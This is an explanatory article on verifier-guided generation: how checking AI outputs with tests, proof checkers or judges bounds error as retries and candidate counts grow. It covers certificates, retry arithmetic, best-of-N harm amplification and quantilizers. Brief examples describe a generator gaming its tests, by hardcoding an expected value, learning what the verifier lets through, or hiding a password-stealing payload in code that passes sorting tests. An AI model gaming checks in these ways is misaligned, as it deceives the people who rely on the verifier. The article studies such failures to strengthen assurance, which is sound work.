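# Verifier-guided generation: when checking AI outputs keeps its guarantees as generation scales

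## What does it mean to separate generating from checking?

Verifier-guided generation splits an AI system into two parts. The generator proposes outputs, and the verifier checks each one and decides whether the system releases it. For example, a coding assistant might write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, and a theorem-proving system might write thousands of attempted proofs and keep those that a proof checker accepts. The generator is usually a language model or, in robotics, a learned control policy. The verifier can be almost anything that returns a verdict, such as a test suite, a second AI model acting as judge, or a few hundred lines of proof-checking code.

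Separating generating from checking matters for AI safety because large neural networks are very hard to reason about directly. Developers want assurance, meaning confidence backed by evidence or proof, that the released outputs have some stated property. If that assurance rests on the verifier, developers could switch to a larger, faster or less trustworthy generator and keep the same safety argument.

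### A number to factor

One example is the task of writing 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. The specification, which states explicitly what the verifier checks for, is two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The generator, which might be a search program or a person guessing, proposes pairs of numbers, each of which is called a candidate. The verifier multiplies each pair and compares the result with 8,051. It accepts 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051, and rejects 13 and 617, whose product is 8,021.

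Finding the factors of a four-digit number whose smallest prime factor is 83 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, while confirming the answer takes one multiplication. The difference is negligible at four digits, but it grows quickly as numbers get longer. RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two large primes, belongs to a series of challenge numbers meant to test how hard factoring is, since RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Factoring it took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

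In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, the next number to be factored after RSA-250. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that he gave almost no account of his method beyond crediting "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. A member of the RSA-250 team told the magazine that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. Lu's method of generating the factor was opaque and his account of it dubious, but neither affected the answer, because anyone could divide RSA-260 by the factor and find no remainder.

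A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate that violates the specification. Multiplying the factors out in full is sound. Checking only the last three digits of the product is quicker but unsound. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints RSA-260 with both its factors, which end in 581 and 379. Since 581 × 379 = 220,199, the product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. However, a verifier that checked only those digits would also accept an astronomical number of wrong pairs.

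A verifier is complete if it never rejects a candidate that meets the specification. An otherwise correct verifier for factorizations of 8,051 that rejected any factor above 90 would be sound but incomplete, because it would reject 83 and 97. A verifier that rejected everything would also be sound, but it would be useless, so a soundness claim means little unless we also know how often the system produces an output.

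When no candidate passes, the system abstains, meaning it releases nothing or hands over to a safe fallback. A request for the factors of 8,053, which is prime, should end this way however long the search runs. But abstaining doesn't show that 8,053 is prime, because a generator that is bad at factoring could produce the same result. To release the statement "8,053 is prime", the system would need a different specification and different evidence.

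The specification can also be wrong. If its designers leave out the words "both greater than 1", the verifier accepts the pair 1 and 8,051. The verifier is still sound with respect to the specification they wrote, but that specification doesn't match what they wanted.

### When checking is cheaper, and when it is not

Factoring is hard because the generator must search a vast space of possible answers, while the verifier checks only one. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't imply that checking is easier than generating in general. For example, it is trivial to write a program that eventually halts, but no procedure can decide for every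 program whether it halts.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* illustrates how much the effort of checking, relative to generating, varies across everyday tasks. A finished sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. A plan with long-term effects is similarly hard to check, because the verifier must either predict those effects or wait for them.

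Whether checking is easier than generating depends partly on how many correct answers a question has. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that when there is only one, checking is never much harder than generating, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare it with a proposed one. The paper adds that this can reverse when there are many correct answers, because the generator needs to find only one of them, possibly an easy one, while the verifier has to judge any answer it is given, including borderline cases. Essays and programs, for example, have enormous numbers of acceptable versions.

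Designers can make checking easier relative to generating. Wei points out that an answer key, or a test suite with good coverage, takes effort to create once and then makes every later check easy. Designers can also give up completeness. A verifier does not have to classify every possible program correctly if it may reject any program whose good behaviour is not obvious.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models check better than they generate. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, human annotators marked each step right or wrong, and each model then judged its own steps. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This shows only that each model rejected more wrong steps than right ones, because a model that approved every step would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly. For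 factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found no gap between generating and verifying, and reports experiments on synthetic facts that did find one, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and argues that for coding agents the old asymmetry is reversing: models now produce complex programs easily, and judging those programs reliably has become harder than writing them. Its main reason is that people cannot fully write down what they want. Some of the test suites it examined checked behaviour unrelated to the stated task, or required a typographical error in the output. This is consistent with the factoring example, because running a test suite is still easy. It is hard to obtain tests whose results show whether a program does what people want.

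### Certificates: making the generator do the work

A verifier can require each candidate to come with a certificate, which is extra evidence, such as a proof, that makes the candidate easy to check. The generator then has to find that evidence. Some research includes easier checking in the definition of a certificate. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), for example, requires the check to have lower computational complexity than any known way of computing the answer.

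The classic treatment is by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*. A certifying algorithm takes an input and returns an answer together with a witness, and a separate checker accepts only if the witness proves that this answer is right for this input. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. Checking that 6 divides both numbers is not enough, because 3 would pass too. The witness is a pair of integers, here −1 and 3, such that

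(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

In the equation 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A version of Euclid's algorithm produces the pair −1 and 3 as a by-product. The user does not need to know how the algorithm found the pair or why such a pair always exists.

Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this idea through a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library included a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no two edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. The mistake was in the implementation of an algorithm well known to be correct, and it took days to find. The program already returned an embedding that a user could check when the answer was "yes", but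 it returned nothing to support a "no". The repaired version also justified each "no" by pointing to a part of the graph that has one of two forms known to be impossible to draw without crossings. At first this certifying version was slower, running in time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while the old one had run in linear time. Mehlhorn and Näher later found a linear method. For many other problems, nobody has yet found a suitable certificate.

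An output check can still hold when the argument for trusting the generator fails, as a recent case shows. The standard library of the programming language Go contains a greatest-common-divisor routine that helps generate RSA keys. Comments in the code justified it by citing a computer-checked proof about a different implementation, Google's BoringSSL. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, found that the Go version differed from BoringSSL's in two ways that each broke the proof, and that three code reviewers had missed both. But the key-generation code tests the routine's result before using it. Arquint and one of the library's maintainers concluded that a wrong result would have led to an error message and no key, rather than a bad key. Abstention usually involves this tradeoff, giving up an output to avoid a bad one. Arquint later proved that the routine had been giving correct results all along.

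Proof-carrying code extends certificates to whole programs from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to packet filters, small routines that run inside an operating system's core, the kernel, and decide which network packets an application receives. A faulty filter could overwrite the kernel's memory. The scheme runs as follows:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. For packet filters it allows reading only the packet and a scratch area, writing only to the scratch area, and jumping only forward in the code. It also puts certain processor registers off limits.
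2. The outside programmer supplies machine code along with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The kernel computes, from the code it has received, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code is safe.
4. The kernel checks that the enclosed proof really proves that formula, and only then loads the code.

An attacker can't get unsafe code accepted by tampering with it. Changing the code normally changes the formula to be proved, so the old proof no longer fits. If the attacker supplies a new proof that does fit, the changed code is safe.

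Generating a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds with what Necula and Lee call a toy theorem prover, and checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The core of the checker was about five pages of C. The filters then ran with no further checks, roughly ten times faster than standard interpreted filters.

The rule that allows only forward jumps deliberately gives up completeness. No procedure can tell for every program whether it halts, but a program that only jumps forward must reach its end. The rule therefore makes halting trivial to check, but it rejects every filter that contains a loop, including harmless ones. The policy also doesn't check whether a filter selects the right packets, so a filter that discarded every packet would pass.

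In the follow-up *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula writes that the receiver must still trust the implementation of the checking algorithm and the soundness of the receiver's own safety policy. Both belong to the trusted base, which consists of the software, hardware and assumptions that must be correct for an acceptance to mean anything. The trusted base does not include the programmer. Necula contrasts this with cryptographic signatures, which establish who produced the code. A signature does not show that the code is safe, since trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith.

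*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this separation to machine learning. A model's accuracy is an average over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer to any particular input is correct. The paper proposes training a model to prove each answer to a verifier through an interactive proof, a series of questions and responses. It demonstrates this with a transformer that computes greatest common divisors and proves them correct. Training affects how often the model can prove its answer, but the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, regardless of training.

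Interactive proofs often allow a small probability of error, but it is an error that designers can bound in advance. *iSMC* (2026), a tool that checks properties of system designs and certifies its results, has such a bound. If its record of a computation contains a false assertion, the verifier accepts it with probability at most

(4nN + n) / p,

where N is the number of operations, n the number of variables and p the size of the number system in which the verifier does its arithmetic. With a million operations, 100 variables and p around 2⁶¹, that comes to less than two in ten billion. The formula contains no term for the skill or honesty of whoever wrote the record.

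### Four ways to connect the parts

Systems differ in what passes between verifier and generator while they handle a request.

| Loop | What the verifier returns | What the generator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling: draw candidates until one passes or the budget runs out | Accept or reject, for each finished candidate | Nothing; each draw is a fresh attempt |
| Best-of-N: draw N candidates and release the top scorer | A score for each finished candidate | Nothing |
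| Constrained generation: block forbidden steps while the candidate takes shape | The steps still allowed at this point | Which next steps are closed |
| Iterative refinement: revise a rejected candidate and resubmit it | A verdict with reasons, such as an error message or a critique | Whatever the reasons reveal, including how the verifier works |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish the first two loops: verification accepts or rejects each candidate independently against a standard of correctness, while ranking picks the best of several. Plain best-of-N therefore always returns a candidate, even when all of them are bad, unless the designers add a minimum score. Stroebl et al. also note that real systems combine these methods freely. A gate on an AI agent's actions is also an accept-or-reject check, applied before the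 agent acts on the world.

A verifier that explains its verdict gives the generator more information than one that only reports pass or fail, and how much that matters depends on the check. If the task is to factor a number and the verifier reports that 13 × 617 is 30 too small, the hint is harmless, because a wrong pair of factors fails the check no matter what the generator knows. But if the verifier reports that a test expected the value 42, the generator could write a program that passes the test by returning 42 without computing it.

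### The claim, and three numbers that people confuse

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even an inscrutable AI system could be made to supply safety proofs for the actions it recommends, and that people could validate those proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI of broadly human ability or beyond.) They point out that a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

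A verifier is sound if every candidate it accepts meets the specification. This property covers all candidates, wherever they come from, so it still holds when someone replaces the generator or when the number of requests reaches a billion. Assurance could therefore rest on the verifier, without any assumptions about the generator.

Most verifiers in use are not sound, however. Unit tests and AI judges accept some bad candidates, and their error rate is an average over the mistakes that a particular generator tends to make, so it can change with a different generator. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much more thorough ones. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. The tests may be worse at catching weak models' mistakes, or weak models may just make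 more mistakes for the tests to miss.

Suppose a verifier accepts every good candidate and 1% of bad ones, so its false-acceptance rate is 1%. If half of a generator's candidates are good, then out of 10,000 candidates the verifier accepts 5,000 good ones and 50 bad ones, and about 1% of the accepted candidates are bad. If only 1% of a generator's candidates are good, the same verifier accepts 100 good ones and 99 bad ones out of 10,000, and about half of the accepted candidates are bad. The precision of acceptance, which is the share of accepted candidates that are good, falls from about 99% to about 50%, even though the verifier and its false-acceptance rate are the same.

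The number of bad outputs released in a year also depends on volume. If the first system releases a million outputs a year, about 10,000 are bad. If its developers then cut the share of bad releases to a tenth of what it was while use grows a hundredfold, the yearly count rises to 100,000. A customer who relies on a single output cares about the share, but the yearly count matters when a harm is so severe that one instance is too many. Knowing that the verifier catches 99% of bad candidates isn't enough to calculate either figure.

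## How often does a bad output get through an accept-or-reject check?

A false-acceptance rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a given bad candidate. A system that retries may check many candidates for the same request, some of them good. The probability that a request ends in a bad output therefore also depends on how often the generator produces a good candidate, how often the verifier accepts good candidates, and how many attempts the system allows.

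### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a system draws candidates for one task until the verifier accepts one, or until it has drawn N. Each candidate is good with probability p. The verifier accepts a good candidate with probability t and a bad one with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. Each draw then has three possible results:

- The verifier accepts a good candidate, with probability a = tp.
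- The verifier accepts a bad candidate, with probability b = f(1 − p).
- The verifier rejects the candidate, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + b.

To release a good output on the third draw, for example, the system needs two rejections and then a good acceptance, which has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up the corresponding terms for draws 1 to N gives the chance of releasing a good output:

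(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, a/s, is the precision of acceptance, meaning the chance that an accepted output is good. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts an output within N draws. Replacing a with b in the first factor gives the chance of releasing a bad output. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of releasing a good output approaches a/s. More draws cannot raise it above a/s, because every accepted draw has the same odds, a to b, of being good rather than bad.

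The table applies the formula to two generators checked by the same verifier, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. An f of 5% is realistic, since *AgentProofBench* (2026) measured 3.5% for one kind of automatic check on web agents. The first generator is right 10% of the time, and the second is right 0.1% of the time.

| Result of a request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
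| p = 0.1: good output | 9.0% | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| p = 0.1: bad output | 4.5% | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| p = 0.1: no output | 86.5% | 23% | 0.1% | 0% |
| p = 0.001: good output | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| p = 0.001: bad output | 5.0% | 40% | 91% | 98% |
| p = 0.001: no output | 94.9% | 59% | 7% | 0% |

With the first generator, precision stays at 67% however many attempts the system makes, but the chance that a request ends in a bad output rises from 4.5% to 33% as it makes more attempts. Precision is a share of released outputs, while the risk per request is a share of all requests, including those that end in abstention. Retrying turns some abstentions into releases, and a third of these new releases are bad, the same share as before.

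With the second generator, precision is under 2%, and 91% of requests end in a bad output when attempts are limited to 50. To reach 99% precision, the verifier's f would have to be about 0.1% for the first generator and about 0.001% for the second. For hard tasks, the f needed for a given precision shrinks roughly in proportion to p.

A reliability figure means little unless the retry limit is reported with it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls the retry budget an unreported confounder in evaluations of AI agents, because the usual figures treat each task as one draw. In a loop, the gate checks new attempts at the same task until it accepts one, so each retry is another chance to accept a bad output.

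The risk of error grows with the number of steps an agent takes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses an agent that retries each step until a check accepts it. Each step takes 1/s model calls on average and is wrong with probability b/s, and a chain of n steps contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − b/s)^n. With the same verifier and a generator that is right 90% of the time, b/s is 0.6%, but the chance of at least one wrong step in 100 is 46%.

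### When every candidate is bad

Sometimes the generator cannot produce a good candidate, for instance because the task is impossible. Then p = 0, precision is zero, and the chance of releasing something bad is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

For f = 0.05, this is 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. The system should abstain in this case, but each additional attempt makes that less likely.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise a common way of certifying controllers for physical systems. In their example, a gate tests each proposed action against its own noisy measurement and wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. Every proposed action is unsafe in the system's current state, and the controller executes the first one the gate admits. Certifying the gate at 5% per action would badly understate the risk of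 the whole loop, because each retry gives the gate another chance to admit an unsafe action, even if the generator isn't trying to defeat it.

### Errors that go together

The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different candidates for the same task are independent. Wan and colleagues also give the two extremes when every candidate is bad. If the verifier's mistakes always coincide, so that it accepts either all of the bad candidates or none, the chance of releasing a bad output stays at 5% however many times the system retries. If the mistakes never coincide, the chance after N attempts is N × f, up to a maximum of 100%.

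The second extreme could arise if a generator works through 20 different wrong answers without repeating any, and the verifier wrongly accepts exactly one of them. The verifier's false-acceptance rate on an answer picked at random from the 20 is 5%, but the system is certain to release a wrong answer by the twentieth attempt. If the verifier's errors were independent, the chance of releasing a wrong answer within 20 attempts would be 64%.

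Blind spots may also be confined to particular tasks. Suppose one task in twenty has tests so weak that everything passes, and the tests for all other tasks are perfect. The average false-acceptance rate is again 5%, but retrying adds no risk, because the weak tests accept a bad candidate on the first attempt and the perfect tests never accept one. With a verifier whose f is 5% on every task, by contrast, 50 attempts bring the risk to 92%. Developers can't tell these two verifiers apart by checking one candidate per task, so they have to test many bad candidates for each.

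The formula doesn't cover two other kinds of retrying. In the first, a system reruns an unreliable test on the same program until it passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as selecting for noise in the testing equipment, because extra programs are accepted by luck. In the second, the generator learns from each rejection what the verifier lets through, so f rises from one attempt to the next. *Bounded Loops* notes that the calculation above is too optimistic in this case.

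### Programs that pass weak tests

In the best-known experiments on this problem, from November 2024, Stroebl and colleagues reran passing programs against more thorough tests. The original tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, each exercise with a few unit tests. The more thorough tests came from the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a version that also truncated every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

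Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, so precision capped their accuracy at a lower level. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is above a weak model's precision, the weak model cannot catch up however many times it retries. Many of the weaker models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP+ exercises.

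Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs do harm. They gave each correct release a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong release, and treated computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

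A small but nonzero limit on attempts can be optimal because tasks differ in difficulty. For a single task, if the penalty for a wrong release is C, each attempt gains a − Cb on average, so the system should keep trying indefinitely when that is positive and never start when it is negative. Across many tasks, the generator gets through the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where bad acceptances are more common. Precision across all tasks therefore falls as the limit rises, even though it is constant for each task.

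The same paper illustrates this with a simplified model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama finds 58% of tasks easy and gets them right 87% of the time. It gets the other 42% right only 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, 16% of the programs that pass are wrong. By the fifth attempt, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and 63% of the programs that pass on that attempt are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

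For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more gradually with the number of attempts than for the other models, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when the penalty for an error was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

### Iyengar's formula and its tests

In October 2026, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved the formula for a slightly different procedure, in which the system draws all N candidates first and then releases one of the accepted ones at random. The proof gives each candidate an imaginary arrival time u between 0 and 1. Picking at random among the accepted candidates is then equivalent to picking whichever of them arrived first. Take a candidate that arrives at time u. With probability a it is good and passes. Each of the other N − 1 candidates has a chance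 su of both arriving earlier and passing, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − su)^(N − 1). Averaging over u and adding up the N candidates gives

N × a × ∫₀¹ (1 − su)^(N − 1) du = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The argument extends to candidates from several generators, each with its own a and s. Iyengar also shows that a system with false-acceptance rate f produces a good output almost as often as one with the same t and no false acceptances, with a difference of at most N × f. With a small budget, an imperfect verifier therefore looks nearly perfect, and a short trial can fail to reveal the ceiling.

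The formula was tested only on public data, and most of the models that produced it are old by 2026 standards. The mathematics data were 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3 and Gemma models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The data for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, came from 17 models ranging from CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated at least one correct attempt on 98% of the MATH problems, a share known as its coverage, but selecting its most common answer gave the right one on only about 43%.

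Differences in difficulty also affect coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the success rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that calculating coverage from the average success rate overstates it whenever problems differ in difficulty.

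Iyengar then used small pilots to forecast success with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. With a simulated verifier and 32 attempts per problem in the pilot, the forecasts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. Extending a power law, the usual method, was off by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. The advantage was much smaller with real tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and the forecasts were off by 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law. The ceiling therefore shows most clearly with a simulated verifier whose error rates Iyengar chose. The real tests on CodeContests accepted no wrong programs for most problems and many for a few, which resembles the case of task-specific blind spots.

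The proof assumes that candidates are independent once the task is fixed, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the results when N is large. Bay and Yearick found that the dependence between correct answers to the same problem was close to zero in the logs they examined. This supports the assumption for fresh draws from the same prompt, but it doesn't cover agents that remember their earlier attempts.

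### Do stronger generators fool the verifier more?

Iyengar's analysis of the HumanEval data helps explain why weak models' passing programs were wrong more often. Weak models made more mistakes, although the tests caught a larger share of them. The tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the share of wrong programs accepted (f) rose almost in step with ability.

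The two papers use the term "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that the tests accept (f), which rises. Both trends can occur in the same models. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests accept every correct program. If a model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, then 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, then 97% are correct. The stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, perhaps because they are nearly right, but it produces far fewer of them.

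The rise in f weakens assurance. In this data, the improvement in p more than offset it, but p depends on the generators, and the purpose of relying on the verifier was to avoid depending on how good they are.

If a verifier gives scores, developers can reset its pass mark for each generator, which partly corrects for a stronger generator's wrong answers passing more often. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers. At a fixed pass mark, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often under only 9. Pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to reset. Resetting it also requires correct labels for the new generator's answers, so developers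 still have to measure the verifier again.

A stricter verifier also rejects more good outputs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Iyengar found that passing an agent's single attempt through an AI verifier lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The analysis counts submitting no fix as a failure, so someone who worries more about bad fixes than missing ones might still prefer the filter.

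More recent systems show similar problems. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, gave 100 hard exam questions to the model gpt-6-luna. With 64 attempts instead of one, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 73.6% to 96.0%, but the answer the model gave the highest probability was right only 76.7% of the time. The ceiling has a different formula here because this method selects the top-scoring answer instead of accepting or rejecting each one.

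*FeatureArc* (2026) examined coding agents that add features to a program in stages and write their own tests. Of the stages where the agent's tests passed, 52.7% also passed hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply a t of about 0.77 and an f of about 0.70, so the agents' tests barely distinguished working code from broken code. Errors also carried over from one stage to the next. When the agent's tests passed, the code failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded and 75.5% of the time if it had failed. A calculation that treats the steps of a chain as independent would miss this carryover.

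### A verifier with no false acceptances

If f = 0, then b = 0 and the precision ceiling is 100%. The chance of releasing a candidate that violates the specification is zero for every N and p, even if the verifier's other mistakes depend on one another. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example, because a proof that passes is correct.

Even without false acceptances, the system may need a lot of computation. It needs 1/(tp) attempts on average, so with t = 0.9, the generator that is right once in a thousand times needs about 1,100 attempts. If it stops after 50, it releases a good output for 4.4% of requests and abstains for the rest. With f = 0.05, it releases a good output for only 1.6%, because the check usually accepts a bad output first, which ends the search. Removing false acceptances therefore also increases the number of good outputs released.

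When a verifier wrongly rejects good candidates, the system usually just needs more attempts. But it can never succeed on a task if the verifier rejects every good candidate or the generator never produces one. Bay and Yearick show that with an accurate verifier, coverage keeps rising towards all the problems that the generator can solve.

Generation can still require an enormous amount of computing. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) consider a system that works on each problem until it solves it. If enough problems are very hard, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite. This happens even if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the few nearly impossible problems dominate the average. Published measurements suggest that the average is usually infinite for language models. The researchers propose moving to the next problem after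 every failed attempt and returning to the unsolved ones later. They prove that this solves more problems for the same budget than any other way of allocating independent attempts when the problems' difficulty is unknown in advance.

A verifier that is almost sound needs a limit on attempts. If it accepts a bad output with probability f, and f stays the same across attempts, the chance of releasing a bad output in N attempts is at most N × f. This bound holds even if the verifier's errors are correlated. With an f of one in a million, 1,000 attempts per request keep the risk to at most 0.1%. With a million attempts at a task the generator cannot solve, the risk is 63% if the errors are independent.

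## How much can selection multiply a rare harm?

The calculations so far concern bad outputs that the verifier checks for but sometimes misses. A candidate can also be harmful in a way that the verifier doesn't check for. For example, a test suite for a sorting function will accept a program that sorts the list correctly and also copies the user's passwords to a stranger. The false-acceptance rate for that harm is close to 100%, and better sorting tests won't lower it. The user's only protection is that the generator rarely writes such programs, and selecting one output from many can weaken that protection.

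### Two upper limits

Suppose a generator produces a harmful output with probability h. A best-of-N system releases one of its N candidates, so it can release something harmful only if at least one of the N is harmful. The chance of that is at most the sum of the N separate chances:

chance of a harmful release ≤ N × h.

This has the same form as the N × f limit on false acceptances, and it holds for any scoring rule.

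A system that draws until the verifier accepts has another limit. If the verifier accepts a share s of all candidates, the share that are both harmful and accepted is at most h, so

share of accepted outputs that are harmful ≤ h / s.

A stricter verifier therefore leaves more room for harms it doesn't check. If the system stops after N draws, both limits apply.

If h is one in a million and N is 1,000, the limit is again 0.1%. Over a million requests, a system that releases its first draw would release about one harmful output, while the best-of-1,000 system could release up to about 1,000. A system that draws until a verifier with a 1% acceptance rate accepts an output could release up to 100.

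How close a system gets to the limit depends on how the verifier scores the harmful outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact chance that best-of-N releases a particular output as F^N − G^N, where F is the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than this one and G is the share that score lower. If the harmful outputs have the highest scores, then F = 1 and G = 1 − h, and the chance of a harmful release is 1 − (1 − h)^N. In the example this is 0.09995%, almost exactly the limit.

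The effect reverses for outputs lower in the ranking. With N = 1,000, a rare output that scores higher than 99.9% of the others becomes about 370 times as likely. One that scores higher than only 99% becomes about 1/23 as likely, because another candidate nearly always scores higher. If harm is independent of the score, its probability stays at h. Selection is dangerous when the verifier gives harmful outputs high scores, as a speed test would if the fastest programs were those that skip a security check.

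The limits are of little use once N or 1/s approaches 1/h. Developers also have to re-estimate h whenever they replace the generator, because h, unlike a verifier's soundness, is a property of the generator.

Estimating h is hard because the harm is rare. If h is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 outputs will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal activations to make a similar but less safe model, samples from that, and reweights the results to match the original. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt.

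### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule with a fixed limit on how far it can multiply a harm. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If human traders rarely do things that cause crashes, a quantilizer that starts from their behaviour will rarely do them either.

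Picking from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was in the baseline. Each action's contribution to the expected cost therefore grows at most tenfold. In general,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost of the baseline) / q,

provided no action has a negative cost. The scores can be wrong and can even favour harmful actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the baseline to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a strong optimizer might end up choosing only among bad apples.

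Best-of-N has a similar limit of N instead of 1/q, which rises as cheaper computing allows more candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the possible multiplier from 100 to 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1% could also draw 10,000 candidates, but it would pick at random from the best 100, so its multiplier would stay at 100 or less.

Taylor proved that if designers know nothing about the cost except that the baseline's expected cost is low, no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee. A rule that sometimes takes actions the baseline never takes has no guarantee.

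The guarantee is useful only if the baseline's expected harm is low, counting severity as well as frequency. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm ten million times as bad as an ordinary mistake is as bad, on average, as ten ordinary mistakes, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could multiply that by 100. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate this expected harm. If the baseline is an untrusted language model rather than a person, the guarantee only limits harm relative to what that model already does.

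Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also assumes a limit on how good the effects left out of the score can be, though they can be arbitrarily bad. Without that limit, large benefits from some baseline actions could cancel out large harms from others, so the baseline could look harmless on average even if its top-scoring actions were all harmful. Only copying the baseline would then have a guarantee.

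MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each step separately with q = 10%, each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to ten, so a six-step sequence can become up to a million times as likely.

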